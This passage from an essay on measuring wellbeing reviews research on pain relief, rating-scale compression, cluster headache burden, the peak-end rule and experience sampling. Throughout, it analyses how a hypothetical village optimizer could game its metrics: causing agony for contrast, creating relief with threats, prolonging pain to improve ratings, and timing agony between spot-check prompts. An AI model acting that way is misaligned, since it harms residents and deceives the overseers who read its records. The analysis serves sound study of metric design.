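Roels adds satiation and finds that breaks can also help. In one set of examples, he takes five activities with service levels from 1 to 5 and searches every order for the one that satisfies the customer most. For some parameters, the best order has a low point in the middle, which lets satiation wear off and lowers the reference level before the finish. He concludes that excellence in every activity can be counterproductive as well as expensive. *Everything in Moderation* calls a related consideration the "de-satiation motive", which is absent from models that value each period separately.

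The designer in these examples mostly works with a fixed set of activities. *A Theory of Interior Peaks* (Li, Dai and Qi, 2021) also lets the designer choose which activities to include. It assumes that customers remember the best activity better than the rest. It finds that when that activity belongs in the middle of the programme, a low point should come immediately before or after it. The best selection may consist of only the activities with the highest and lowest utility. A designer with plenty of decent activities available might therefore include a poor one for contrast.

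*The Engineering of Consumer Experiences Under Affect Assimilation and Quality Contrast* distinguishes *quality contrast*, in which a high-quality activity makes the next one seem worse by comparison, from *affect assimilation*, in which enjoying an activity makes the next one more enjoyable. The paper finds both effects in data on films, books, tourist attractions and restaurant meals, and shows that because of assimilation, the best activity may belong at the beginning or in the middle of a sequence.

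Assimilation, in which a miserable hour makes the next one worse, protects people only if bad feelings linger more than good ones. Suppose that in the first worked example, half of each period's feeling carries over into the next. Period 2 then feels neutral instead of +5, because the lingering misery cancels the relief. But the later relief also lingers, so the total over ten periods is still only about -0.2. The agony would lower the total substantially only if its effects lasted in a way that relief does not, as they do in trauma.

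All of this research concerns services. Roels's examples include music concerts, fitness classes, museum tours and dental procedures. The lowest point of a concert is a dull song, and a listener who finds it unbearable can usually leave. Roels's model, however, assumes that customers are *captive*, meaning that they stay from beginning to end. He notes that a provider judged on the gap between satisfaction and expectation may gain by setting low expectations, but only if the customer is captive. Residents who depend on one optimizer for their food, work and medication are closer to being captive than concertgoers are.

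### Relief in the laboratory

The models assume that a worse background makes the same event feel better. Leknes, Berna and colleagues (2013) tested this with pain in *The importance of context*. They applied heat to the left forearms of 16 healthy volunteers in a brain scanner. Before the experiment, they found the temperatures that each person felt as warm but not painful (39.4°C on average), moderately painful (48.9°C) and intensely painful (53.3°C). Each burst of heat stayed at its target temperature for four seconds.

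Every volunteer took part in two sessions of 24 trials, in an order that varied between people. In the control session, a green screen signalled a warm stimulus. Half the time the warmth came, and half the time an upward arrow appeared and the volunteer got moderate pain instead. In the relief session, a red screen signalled intense heat. Half the time it came, and half the time a downward arrow appeared and the volunteer instead got moderate pain, at the same temperature as in the control session.

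After each burst, volunteers rated the sensation on a line from very painful to very pleasant, which the researchers converted to a scale from -5 to +5. Moderate pain averaged -1.2 when the alternative was warmth and +1.1 when the alternative was intense pain, so the same heat went from painful to mildly pleasant. A separate rating of how people felt about the outcome rose from -0.8 to 2.3. Moderate pain also caused a smaller skin conductance response and less activity in two brain regions associated with pain when the alternative was intense pain.

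This is good evidence that contrast can change how pain feels at the time, not just how people describe it later. But an optimizer would also have to count the intense pain used to create the contrast. Volunteers rated the intense pain -4.0 and the harmless warmth +2.6. Each outcome occurred half the time, so the average sensation was -1.45 in the relief session and +0.7 in the control session. Relief improved ratings in the moderate trials by 2.3 points, but replacing warmth with intense pain lowered ratings in the other trials by 6.6.

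Even that comparison makes the relief session look better than it was, because it covers only the sensations. Volunteers also rated the dread they had felt on seeing the warning, and these ratings averaged 5.7 in the relief session and 2.7 in the control session. An average of the heat ratings alone would leave out this part of the experience, which came with every warning, including those that ended in relief.

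Leknes and colleagues note several limits of their experiment. The scale allowed only one answer between painful and pleasant, so people who felt both had to combine them. The design also could not separate the effect of expecting worse pain from that of having it in the range of possible outcomes. Drawing on research with monkeys, they predict that the effect they found would shrink or vanish if a single session mixed warmth, moderate pain and intense pain. The distinction between expectation and range matters for the model, in which the reference level depends on past conditions. If that level depends mainly on what people expect, an optimizer could create relief with threats alone, at least until people stopped believing them.

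Other experiments measure the pleasure people feel when pain stops. One explanation is the *opponent-process theory*, which holds that any departure from a person's normal state sets off an opposite reaction. Under this theory, when pain ends abruptly, the reaction remains and the person feels pleasure. In *Inter-subject variability of pleasant pain relief using a data-driven approach*, Henri, Marchand and colleagues (2022) asked 122 healthy volunteers to keep one arm in water at 10°C for up to two minutes. The volunteers rated their pain during this time, then the pleasure of relief for the next four minutes, on a scale from 0 (relief but no pleasure) to 100 (the most intense pleasure possible).

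Pleasure averaged 41.2 over the four minutes, and people who had been in more pain generally enjoyed the relief more. The researchers sorted the volunteers into four groups by how their pain changed over time. The group with the least pain averaged 17.9 for pain and 25.7 for pleasure, while the group with the most averaged 68.3 for pain and 58.0 for pleasure.

The experiment gives no basis for weighing the unpleasantness ratings against the pleasure ratings, because the two scales have different end points and no common unit. The unpleasantness of the cold water averaged 43.6 over two minutes. If a point on each scale counted as an equal amount of feeling, multiplying by duration would give about 87 units of bad experience followed by 165 of good. The time integral would then be positive, implying that everyone would benefit from a cold bath. The pleasure scale also had no negative values,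 so volunteers whose arms still ached could not report it on that scale.

The comparison between groups is weak evidence that the pleasure of relief grows more slowly than the pain. Average pain was nearly four times as high in the most affected group as in the least affected, while average pleasure was only a little more than twice as high. The evidence is weak because the groups consist of different people, who may also use the scales differently. Relief also varies in length. Henri and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which three-second bursts of pain were followed by about five seconds of pleasure.

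Pain can also improve unrelated pleasures. *Gaining the Upper Hand?* (Vetterlein, Kirrinnis and colleagues, 2026) summarizes experiments on this by Bastian and colleagues. People who had just held a hand in ice water for 90 seconds enjoyed a chocolate biscuit more than people whose hand had been in water at room temperature. In a related study, people who had just been in pain were more sensitive to various flavours. These effects are closer to what the optimizer would need than relief when pain stops, because the pain improved a separate experience, but the added enjoyment of a biscuit is small compared with the pain of 90 seconds in ice water.

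### From mild pain to agony

None of these experiments involved anything like Spiked's two periods at -10, and no ethics committee would approve one that did. The volunteers agreed to take part, knew roughly what was coming, and had good reason to believe it would end soon and leave no injury. Henri and colleagues chose a temperature that people could tolerate for two minutes. They excluded anyone with a history of chronic pain or a psychiatric disorder, and warn that people with chronic pain might respond differently.

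Fear of injury, helplessness and not knowing when the pain will end are a large part of what makes real agony so bad, and they may also change how a person feels afterwards. A person who leaves the laboratory is relieved, but torture can spoil the days that follow it. In the model, pain always lowers the reference level and so makes the following hours feel better. If severe suffering can make those hours feel worse instead, the relief in the worked example becomes a further loss, and the episode would lower the total by more than the agony alone does.

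This would deter an optimizer from causing the worst suffering if its records ran long enough to include the damage. The optimizer could still seek pain bad enough to create contrast but mild enough to leave no lasting harm. The experiments cannot show where that range ends, or whether it includes anything below -5 on the scale used here. The two scales cannot be matched because Leknes and colleagues' volunteers rated four seconds of intense heat at -4.0 on a scale that stopped at -5, which left one point for everything worse.

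## How rating scales understate extreme pain

Every total so far has counted an hour rated -10 as exactly twice as bad as an hour rated -5. But people have to fit what they feel onto a scale with a lowest point. If that point covers a much wider range of pain than the others, adding up the ratings understates extreme pain, even when the records are complete.

### Equal steps

Doctors often ask patients to rate pain from 0 (no pain) to 10 (the worst pain possible). Adding up these numbers makes sense only if every step on the scale represents the same increase in pain. Suppose one patient has an hour at 10 and nine hours at 2, while another has ten hours at 3. Their totals are 28 and 30, so the first patient seems to have suffered less. But if the step from 9 to 10 is five times as large as the others, the hour at 10 should count as 14. The first patient's total is then 32, which means the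 first patient suffered more.

*Quantifying the Global Burden of Extreme Pain from Cluster Headaches* (Parra, 2024) compares three ways of converting a pain rating x into an intensity: a straight line, a power such as x², and an exponential such as eˣ. The table shows all three, scaled so that a rating of 1 has an intensity of 1.

| Rating | Linear | Power (x²) | Exponential (eˣ) |
|---|---|---|---|
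| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 55 |
| 7 | 7 | 49 | 403 |
| 9 | 9 | 81 | 2,981 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 8,103 |
| Step from 1 to 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.7 |
| Step from 9 to 10 | 1 | 19 | 5,122 |

The exponential never reaches zero, so a painless hour would count about a third as much as an hour of pain rated 1 unless the analyst sets the weight of painless hours to 0.

These curves resemble the function v in Kahneman and colleagues' theorem, which could also make the bottom of the scale count for more. But v represents a judgement about how much a feeling matters, while these curves represent a claim about how strong it is. A person can hold both views, but using one steep curve for a feeling's strength and another for its importance may correct for the same thing twice.

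Correcting the scale does not always favour people in agony. If only negative ratings are squared, -10 counts as -100 and Steady comes out ahead, as it did when v had the same effect. But people may squeeze intense pleasures into the top of the scale too. If ratings on both sides of zero are squared, Spiked scores 2,250 and Steady only 1,600, because squaring widens the gap between 4 and 5 from 1 to 9 and Spiked has 98 periods rated 5. If the exponential applies on both sides instead, Steady wins easily, with about 2,000 against -10,900 for Spiked. The result therefore depends on how steep the curve is near the end of the scale compared with the middle.

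### The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis

*Valence* is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) propose that the most intense pains and pleasures are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest, and that people have them often enough to matter for policy. They contrast this with "constrained valence", the view that intensity varies at most tenfold or that experiences outside that range are too rare to matter.

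A 2019 survey tested the idea on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. It received 110 responses, 13 of which were removed because they seemed to come from bots or people who were not answering seriously. Respondents described their most painful experiences, rated the worst two from 0 to 10 with one decimal place allowed, and then wrote how many times worse the worst had been than the second worst. They did the same for pleasure. Removing unclear or inconsistent answers left 77 people for each of the two ratio questions. The median answer was 2 for both, so at least half said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next.

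Gómez-Emilsson and Percy argue that only a few more doublings like this one would be needed to reach a hundredfold range. Six doublings give a factor of 64, and seven give 128. But the survey measured only the gap between people's worst and second-worst pains, so it doesn't show that similar gaps continue further down. Someone whose pains range only from 1 to 10 could truthfully answer "twice as bad" if their worst was a 10 and their second worst a 5.

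A comparison within the survey is more persuasive. Most people had rated both experiences near the top of the scale. Scores of 10 and 8, for example, imply a ratio of 1.25. For pain, 86 percent of 65 respondents then described a larger ratio than their own scores implied, and 65 percent described one at least 1.5 times the implied ratio. We would expect this if people squeeze extreme pain into the last few points of the scale.

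The reported gap between people's worst and second-worst experiences could also reflect exaggeration. Someone asked how many times worse an experience was may write "two" because it is the smallest whole number that means "worse". Gómez-Emilsson and Percy acknowledge the risk of hyperbole and suggest that future surveys test for it. They also note that people may remember their worst experience clearly but pick the second almost at random from a dozen others, which would inflate the ratio. But most respondents have probably never had the worst pain a human can feel, so their memories may understate the full range.

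The paper's other analysis simulates 1,000 people who each remember 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences. Intensities follow a normal distribution in one version and a lognormal distribution, which has a longer tail of extreme values, in the other. The lognormal version fits the survey better, but the analysis first rescales all the ratios to run from 0 to 1, so the comparison tests the shape of the distribution and not how large the ratios are. A few exaggerated answers would also produce a long tail.

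### The case against such a wide range

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy answer six objections to their hypothesis, some of which are easy to answer. People may return to their usual level of happiness after a major event, but that does not limit how intense a single moment can be. Neurons need a pause after firing, which limits their activity, but that limit could be very high. Economists find that each extra unit of a good usually adds less satisfaction than the one before, but the practical limit here may also be far above everyday experience.

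Hearing is a harder case because perceived loudness grows roughly with the logarithm of a sound's physical intensity, so an enormous increase in intensity produces a modest increase in sensation. If pain works the same way, terrible injuries may hurt only moderately more than lesser ones. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reply that a person overwhelmed by pain might not notice an increase that still made the experience worse. This reply fits badly with a thought experiment elsewhere in their paper, in which an experimenter raises someone's pain from nothing and counts one step each time the person notices a difference. The number of steps is meant to show that the range of feeling is real rather than a choice of units. But if unnoticed increases also count, the number of noticed steps does not measure that range.

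The evolutionary objection is that intense feelings use energy, so natural selection should have made pain only as strong as needed to change behaviour. The reply is that many sources of pain may occasionally occur together, and the brain needs spare capacity to register them all. Both arguments are speculative. Kaiser and Oswald (2022) provide more direct evidence. They found that the chance of someone changing their job, home or partner rises in roughly a straight line with their reported dissatisfaction. This supports a linear reading of satisfaction scales, but Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reasonably doubt that it applies to pain.

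The designers of some pain scales intended them to be logarithmic. The entomologist Justin Schmidt, who rated insect stings from his own experience, suggested that each point on his scale was ten times as painful as the one below. On the KIP scale for cluster headache, a 10 is supposed to be ten times as intense as a 5. If the same factor applies at every point, each step multiplies the pain by about 1.6, and a 10 is about 63 times as intense as a 1.

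### How people use the numbers

Much of the debate over linear scales concerns life satisfaction. Michael Plant of the Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation that compares charities by their effect on wellbeing, argued in 2020 that people use a 0–10 scale linearly by default because that is the easiest way to make themselves understood. A pilot survey by Samuelsson and colleagues (2023) at the same institute tentatively supported this. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy report that 56 percent of participants said they used the scale linearly. When participants answered on both an 11-point scale and a 10,001-point scale, the group averages were similar, although individuals' answers varied.

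Participants interpreted the ends of the scale differently. Some took them to be the most extreme levels possible for any human, others the most extreme possible for themselves, and a substantial minority used their own past experience. This last interpretation is a problem for comparing pain between people, because someone whose worst pain was a broken arm may rate it 10, the same rating another person gives to something far worse.

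Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that both sides could be right. People may use the scale roughly linearly up to about 8 or 9 and compress everything more intense into the remaining points, producing what they call a kink. They advise analysts to check whether their conclusions would hold if the change from 8 to 10 were as large as the change from 0 to 8. Under that assumption, a 9 counts as 12 and a 10 as 16. The patient with one hour at 10 and nine at 2 would then have a total of 34, compared with 30 for the patient with ten hours at 3. A village board could apply this simple test without settling which curve is correct.

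### Cluster headache and the burden of disease

*Hallmarks of primary headache* (2025) describes cluster headache as a rare disorder with repeated attacks of excruciating pain on one side of the head. According to Parra, most attacks last between 15 minutes and 3 hours. Patients typically have three or four attacks a day for weeks, then none for months or years. People with the chronic form get little or no respite.

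Burish and colleagues (2021) asked 1,604 cluster headache patients to rate the pain of their attacks. The mean rating was 9.7 out of 10, and 72 percent gave a 10. Patients who had also experienced other conditions rated labour pain 7.2 on average, kidney stones 6.9, gunshot wounds 6.0 and migraine 5.4. The scale may understate how much worse cluster headache is than migraine. Read linearly, the ratings make it less than twice as painful, but a patient who has already given one attack a 10 cannot rate a worse one higher.

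Health statistics compress the difference further. The *disability-adjusted life year*, or DALY, measures lost health by adding the years people lose to early death and the years they live with disability. For a headache disorder, the second part is the number of people affected, times the share of their time they spend in attacks, times a *disability weight* from 0 (full health) to 1 (equivalent to death). *The burden of headache disorders in the adult population of Morocco* reports that people with migraine spent 6.0 percent of their time in attacks. The disability weight for migraine is 0.44, so they lost about 2.6 percent of their health.

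Because no weight can exceed 1, an hour of the worst pain imaginable can count at most 2.3 times as much as an hour of migraine. Weights for severe conditions can also be suspiciously close together. Parra cites Sharma, Donaldson and Plant (2020), who observe that terminal cancer has a weight of 0.540 with pain relief and 0.569 without it, so relieving a dying patient's pain lowers the weight by only 0.029.

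Cluster headache has no disability weight in the Global Burden of Disease study, the main source of worldwide DALY estimates. The study's latest headache paper, *Global, regional, and national burden of headache disorders* (2025), covers migraine, tension-type headache and medication-overuse headache. *Headache among children and adolescents in Benin* could estimate lost health only for these three types, because the others had no weights. The study leaves out cluster headache because it is rare. Stovner and colleagues wrote in 2007 that rare but severe headaches impose a great burden on individual patients, but that their total burden on society is "probably quite small compared with that of the common headache types".

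Parra estimated how much time people worldwide spend in cluster headache pain each year. He started from a one-year prevalence of 53 in every 100,000 adults, or about 3 million people, and simulated how often they have attacks, how long the attacks last and how much they hurt. His model gives a total of 74,200 person-years, including 46,200 at a pain rating of 7 or above and 13,600, or nearly 5 million days, at 9 or above.

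That is about 1.6 days a year for each sufferer, but the total is very uncertain. The prevalence range alone, 26 to 95 per 100,000, would put the total time spent at 9 or above between 2.4 and 8.9 million days.

The data on intensity are weaker still, and Parra calls his confidence in them medium-low. His model of untreated attacks relies on diaries from only 66 patients, 42 of whom recorded a single "typical" attack each. In that group, 69 percent of attacks reached 9 or above. A larger diary study, in which patients treated most of their 500 attacks, found a median of about 7. He also assumes that 20 percent of patients have the chronic form, while *Chronic Cluster Headache Is a Rare Disease* puts the share between 3.5 and 13.7 percent. A smaller chronic share would lower the total, because untreated chronic patients spend 596 hours a year in pain in the model, compared with an average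 of about 214 for all patients.

### How the curve decides the ranking

Migraine affects about 1.16 billion people, who spend 8.5 percent of their time in attacks. That comes to about 98 million person-years of pain, over 1,300 times as much as cluster headache causes in Parra's model. Multiplying this by migraine's disability weight of 0.44 gives the official total of about 43 million DALYs. Even if every hour of cluster headache pain had the maximum weight of 1, its total would be only 74,200 DALYs, so a DALY ranking would put migraine far ahead whatever weight cluster headache received.

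Parra finds that, with his assumed spread of migraine intensities, cluster headache overtakes migraine if each extra point on the scale multiplies the badness of pain by about 6. A pain of 9 would then be 0.18 times as bad as a pain of 10, and a pain of 7 only 0.005 times as bad. The worst pain on the scale would be at least ten million times as bad as the mildest. The report's introduction puts this threshold at a factor of only ten thousand, which does not match the example.

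A rough calculation shows how much the comparison between cluster headache and migraine depends on the migraine data. It counts all cluster headache pain at 9 or above as a 10 and ignores cluster headache pain below 9. If all migraine pain is at 4, cluster headache causes more total suffering once each point on the scale multiplies badness by about 4.4. If all migraine pain is at 5.4, the average given by patients who had both conditions, the required factor rises to 6.9. Nobody has measured the worldwide spread of migraine intensities well enough to choose between these figures. Both factors are far higher than the 1.6 implied by the KIP scale, and the hundredfold range in the heavy-tailed valence hypothesis would be much too small for cluster headache to outweigh migraine.

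Cluster headache ranks as the greater burden much more easily if pain below 7 does not count. Parra finds that roughly doubling the weight of pain with each point on the scale is then enough. But this result depends mostly on the decision to ignore milder pain, which the survey evidence about scales neither supports nor refutes.

The evidence for compressed scales shows that a ranking based on disability weights can hide how much of the worst pain a rare condition causes. An official who sees only DALYs would not learn that cluster headache causes millions of days of extreme pain a year. This evidence does not show that cluster headache is a larger problem than migraine overall.

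### Trading severity against duration

One way to choose a curve is to ask people how long they would endure a milder pain to avoid a worse one. An hour at 10 is as bad as 2 hours at 5 on the linear curve, 4 hours on the square curve, and about 148 hours, or six days, on the exponential curve. These predictions are so far apart that even crude experiments could rule out some of the curves.

Health economists ask related questions. In a *time trade-off*, people say how many years of full health they would accept in place of a longer life with some illness. In a *standard gamble*, they say what risk of death they would accept for a cure. These methods usually value whole conditions rather than single hours at different levels of pain. In a 2022 review for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, McAuliffe and Shriver found no experiments that directly tested how people compare such hours,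 and found that people vary in how they weigh severity against duration. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose surveying people on how many reasonably pleasant days they would exchange for bland ones to get one more day as good as the best they could imagine. A version for pain would be more useful here, though harder to ask of anyone who has never felt pain near the top of the scale.

The answers would still need careful interpretation. Someone who would accept 100 hours of pain rated 5 to avoid one hour rated 10 might feel the worse pain as 100 times as intense. They might instead feel it as only ten times as intense but give extra weight to severe pain, or fear that it would leave lasting damage. People who believe that no amount of mild pain is as bad as agony would refuse to name a number of hours.

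Differences between people would be a problem even with perfect data. Suppose the village's optimizer measures badness by squaring everyone's pain ratings, and it replaces five hours at 5 with one hour at 10. The total badness falls from 125 to 100, so the optimizer records an improvement. For a resident whose pain grows as e raised to the rating, the same change makes the total about thirty times worse.

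## What later ratings and spot checks miss

Correcting for a compressed scale requires a rating of each moment, which few organizations collect. Most ask people afterwards how an experience went, or ask how they feel at a handful of moments during the day. Either method can miss much of the severe suffering before anyone adds up the ratings.

### How people rate an experience afterwards

According to the *peak-end rule*, a person's later rating of an episode is close to the average of how it felt at its most intense moment and how it felt at the end. *Duration neglect* is the related finding that an episode's length makes little or no difference to the rating.

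In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) tested how much the length of an experience affects later ratings of it. They used 16 short films, half pleasant, such as views of a coral reef, and half unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each film had a version of about 45 seconds and one of about two minutes. The 32 viewers moved a knob to show how they felt from moment to moment, then gave each film an overall rating. The average of their ratings at the most intense moment and at the end correlated with the overall rating at .77 for pleasant films and .69 for unpleasant ones (1 would be a perfect match). With peak and end held constant, duration correlated with the overall rating at only .06 for pleasant films and -.02 for unpleasant ones.

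Some viewers might have taken "overall" to mean their strongest feeling, so in a second experiment the researchers asked people to help choose clips for a future audience and to minimize the total unpleasantness that audience would experience. Clip length still had no effect on their rankings.

The colonoscopy patients who reported their discomfort every 60 seconds also rated their total pain afterwards. Their procedures lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, but Kahneman and colleagues report that the overall rating had a correlation of .67 with the peak-end average and .03 with duration. The doctors watched the whole procedure but made the same mistake of neglecting its duration. Their opinions on whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic had a correlation of only .05 with how long the procedure took.

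### Adding pain to improve the memory

If people rate an episode by averaging its peak and its end, adding a period of milder pain at the end should improve the rating, even though it adds to the total pain. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an earlier study in which people judged someone else's discomfort from a list of ratings taken every five minutes. They judged 2-5-8-4 to be much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although it only adds five more minutes of discomfort. The extra rating raises the sum from 15 to 19 but lowers the peak-end average from 8 to 6.

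The same paper tested this using real pain, with 32 male students. In the short trial, a student held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the experimenter secretly warmed the water by about one degree. The extra half minute still hurt, though for most students it hurt less. When the students had to choose which trial to repeat, 22 of 32 chose the long one. The effect came mainly from the 21 students whose pain had clearly eased, 17 of whom chose the long trial. Five of the other 11 did. In a repeat of the experiment without moment-by-moment ratings, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

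The students made this choice because they disliked the memory of the long trial less. Relief does not explain it, since they felt more relief after the short trial. Most of them also knew which trial had been longer.

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested a gentler ending to the procedure on 682 hospital patients. For a random half, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which made the average procedure about a minute longer. The worst pain was about the same in both groups, but pain in the final minutes was lower with the extension (1.7 out of 10, compared with 2.5). Patients who had the longer procedure later rated their total discomfort 4.4 on average, and the others rated it 4.9. Over the next five years or so, 53 percent of the patients with the extension and 48 percent of the others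 came back for another colonoscopy. That difference could be chance, and became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the patients' medical histories and test results.

### How far the rule holds

Later research supports duration neglect more firmly than a special role for the peak and the end. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined 174 results in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* and found an average correlation of .58 between the peak-end average and later ratings. Duration had essentially no effect. But the plain average of all the moments predicted the ratings about as well as the peak-end average did. In the trial of 682 patients, average pain was a better predictor (.56) than either the peak (.44) or the final minutes (.33) alone. The plain average also ignores duration, so both averages predict the same rating for an hour of steady pain as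 for five minutes of it.

The two accounts differ on short spikes. Ten minutes of agony will earn a day a bad rating if people remember the peak, but may hardly lower the rating if they remember the average. The evidence on everyday life is mixed. In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) compared later ratings with 131,575 momentary reports from 1,889 people and found that peaks and endings had a disproportionate influence, though how much depended on the wording of the question. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites a study of three national samples in which, by contrast, the duration-weighted average over the day best predicted how people rated it, and they largely ignored how the day ended. An official question about "yesterday" may therefore dilute a short agony much as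 the mean does.

Waiting longer adds other errors. *End-of-visit experience* also cites evidence that the influence of peak and end weakens between three and seven weeks, as people rely more on what they know about such events in general. *Painful Memories* studied older patients who had visited an emergency department and found that only 37 percent reliably recalled their earlier pain after three months. Another 44 percent overestimated it and 19 percent underestimated it, so people do not always remember pain as milder than it was.

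We can't tell from the original experiments how someone would rate Spiked. Kahneman and colleagues point out that the episodes they studied were short, people were passive throughout, and no episode mixed pleasure with pain.

### Opposite blind spots

The table compares the time integral with a rating that follows the peak-end rule exactly.

| Episode | Sum over minutes | Peak-end rating |
|---|---|---|
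| 5 minutes at -8 | -40 | -8 |
| 50 minutes at -8 | -400 | -8 |
| 5 minutes at -8, then 5 at -2 | -50 | -5 |
| 50 minutes at -8, then 5 at -2 | -410 | -5 |

The last episode contains more than ten times as much suffering as the first, yet it gets the better rating. The sum puts all four in a sensible order, but it can hide pain that is surrounded by good hours. If the peak-end rule held for Spiked with the agony in the middle, the rating would be the average of -10 and +5, or -2.5. That is well below Steady's 4, so the rating would reveal the two periods of agony that the total hides. But the rating would stay at -2.5 if the agony lasted 60 periods instead of two, while the total would fall from 470 to -400.

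An optimizer that maximized such ratings would do some good, because making the worst moment milder would raise them. Beyond that, it would have no reason to shorten anyone's pain. If a procedure could stop at its most painful point, continuing until the pain had faded would produce a higher rating. A drug that erased the memory of pain but not the pain itself would also raise ratings, as in the case of the man with two toasters.

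Doctors could use the milder ending deliberately, and Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, considers whether they should. Patients with a better memory of a screening test may be more willing to have it again, which could save lives. But patients would probably want to know that a doctor was prolonging their pain for no immediate medical benefit, and telling them might spoil the effect. The doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits an act with a harmful side effect, does not justify the practice, because the added pain is the means to the better memory. In the terms used for the village, it is instrumentally induced suffering. Armitage also notes that there are other ways to get patients to return. An extra minute of mild discomfort might still be justified if it helped catch a cancer early and the patient agreed to it. An optimizer designed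 only to maximize ratings would add the minute even when no future test depended on it.

Better questions could remove part of the problem. Kahneman and colleagues suggest asking people separately how long an episode lasted and how bad it was on average, then combining the answers. They also report that people who see a short and a long profile side by side almost always choose the one with less pain. If someone had recorded such profiles, a board could therefore avoid duration neglect by looking at them.

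### How often a spot check finds an episode

*Experience sampling*, also called ecological momentary assessment, avoids relying on memory by asking people how they feel now. A phone prompts them several times a day, often at random moments. *What Affects the Completion of Ecological Momentary Assessments in Chronic Pain Research?* (Ono, Schneider and colleagues, 2019) analysed 12 data sets from pain patients, who received about six prompts a day on average for 4 to 28 days.

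Suppose a villager is in agony for ten minutes every day and is awake for 16 hours, or 960 minutes. A random prompt has a 10/960 chance of arriving during the agony, which is about 1 percent. With six independent prompts, the chance that at least one does so is

1 - (1 - 10/960)^6 ≈ 0.061,

or about 6 percent a day. Over 30 days there are 180 prompts, and the chance of at least one hit is 1 - (1 - 10/960)^180, or about 85 percent. So there is a 15 percent chance that a month of records will show nothing at all, even though the villager had 30 episodes.

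The most likely number of hits in a month is one. If the other 179 readings are +5 and this one is -10, the average is 4.92 instead of 5. A board that looked only at averages would not notice the difference. Even someone who read all 180 numbers might think a single -10 had been entered by mistake.

Longer episodes are much easier to catch. When a cluster headache attack comes while the person is awake, six prompts have a 9 percent chance of catching it if it lasts 15 minutes and a 71 percent chance if it lasts three hours. Rare episodes are harder to catch. If the villager's ten minutes of agony came once a month instead of daily, a month of prompts would have only a 6 percent chance of catching it.

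Spot checks work better for a population. If all 100 residents had one such episode a month, the board could expect about six readings of -10 among 18,000. A statistician could use the share of such readings to estimate, correctly, that the village had roughly 1,000 minutes of agony in total. But about 94 of the residents would have no reading of -10, and nobody could tell from the data that they had suffered too.

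These calculations also assume that the timing of the pain is independent of the timing of the prompts. The village's optimizer plans everyone's day, so if it also sends the prompts or can predict them, it can schedule the agony between prompts.

### When people in agony do not answer

A prompt that arrives during agony records it only if the person answers. Suppose residents answer one in five of the prompts that reach them in agony, but answer all other prompts. The chance of finding the daily ten-minute episode at least once in a month then drops from 85 to 31 percent. If everyone lives the Spiked profile and nobody answers at -10, the missing answers raise the measured mean from 4.7 to 5.

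Researchers would not detect this from the response rate. Ten minutes of agony is about 1 percent of a waking day, so even if nobody answered during it, the rate would fall by only about one percentage point. Ordinary studies lose far more responses than that to meetings, showers and flat batteries.

Statisticians call such data *missing not at random*, because whether a value is missing depends on the value itself. *Missing Data in Discrete Time State-Space Modeling of Ecological Momentary Assessment Data* (2023) gives the example of a hospital ward where patients who can still enjoy things are less likely to fill in a questionnaire about loss of pleasure. The completed forms then make the ward look worse than it is. Filling the gaps with answers from patients of the same age, sex and diagnosis does not fix this, because those who answered tend to have lost more pleasure than those who did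 not. In the village the bias is in the opposite direction, so the same method would record ordinary contentment for people who were in agony.

It is hard to establish whether people stop answering when they feel terrible, because a missed prompt leaves no record of how they felt. Most researchers instead test whether a person's previous answer predicts a missed prompt. Murray, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt-level predictors of compliance in an ecological momentary assessment study*, found that young adults who reported more stress, or felt more upset, were more likely to miss the next prompt. Prochnow, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Longitudinal Ecological Momentary Assessment Completion*, found the same for stress in a year-long study, where the odds of answering the next prompt were about 15 percent lower when people reported more stress. That study may understate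 the problem, because it admitted only people who answered at least eight prompts a day in a four-day trial, and half of those it admitted left before the year was over.

Other results are more reassuring. Ono and colleagues found that 701 patients with chronic pain answered 85 percent of their prompts, and that response rates were not noticeably lower among patients with more pain or on days with more pain. *Temporal Dynamics of Internal vs External Entrapment in Suicidal Ideation* reports that earlier suicidal thoughts did not predict missing answers among people starting psychotherapy. But both studies relied on the prompts that people answered. Someone in agony for ten minutes of an otherwise ordinary day could miss the one prompt sent during that time and still have a normal average for the day. Ono and colleagues say they cannot rule this out.

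Two studies examined the moments when participants did not answer. In *Eavesdropping on Missing Data*, Sun, Rhemtulla and Vazire (2021) had 228 students wear an audio recorder for a week, coded the recordings for 46 features, and found very little difference between the moments when students answered and the moments when they did not. This is the best evidence that missing answers are usually harmless, but it comes from fairly healthy students, who probably spent little of the week in agony. *Identifying Occasion-Level Predictors of Momentary Compliance in Ambulatory Assessment* reports on 205 people who were asked afterwards about the prompts they had missed. These people were most likely to have answered when their stress and mood were at typical levels, which suggests that both very bad and very good moments go missing more often.

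Asking people about the prompts they missed seems worth copying. This relies on memory, as later ratings do, but a question such as "Were you in severe pain at three o'clock?" is about a single moment, so duration neglect matters less.

Sensors might also fill some of the gaps. *PULSE* (2026) tests an AI agent that uses sensor data and short diary entries to judge how cancer survivors feel and whether they want help. When the researchers withheld the current diary entry, the agent's average accuracy fell from 0.725 to 0.637. It remained almost as good at judging whether a person was available for help, but became much worse at judging how the person felt. The researchers ran this test only when people had completed the diary entry, so we don't know how accurate the agent is when someone is too unwell to answer.

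## Giving extra weight to worse-off people and moments

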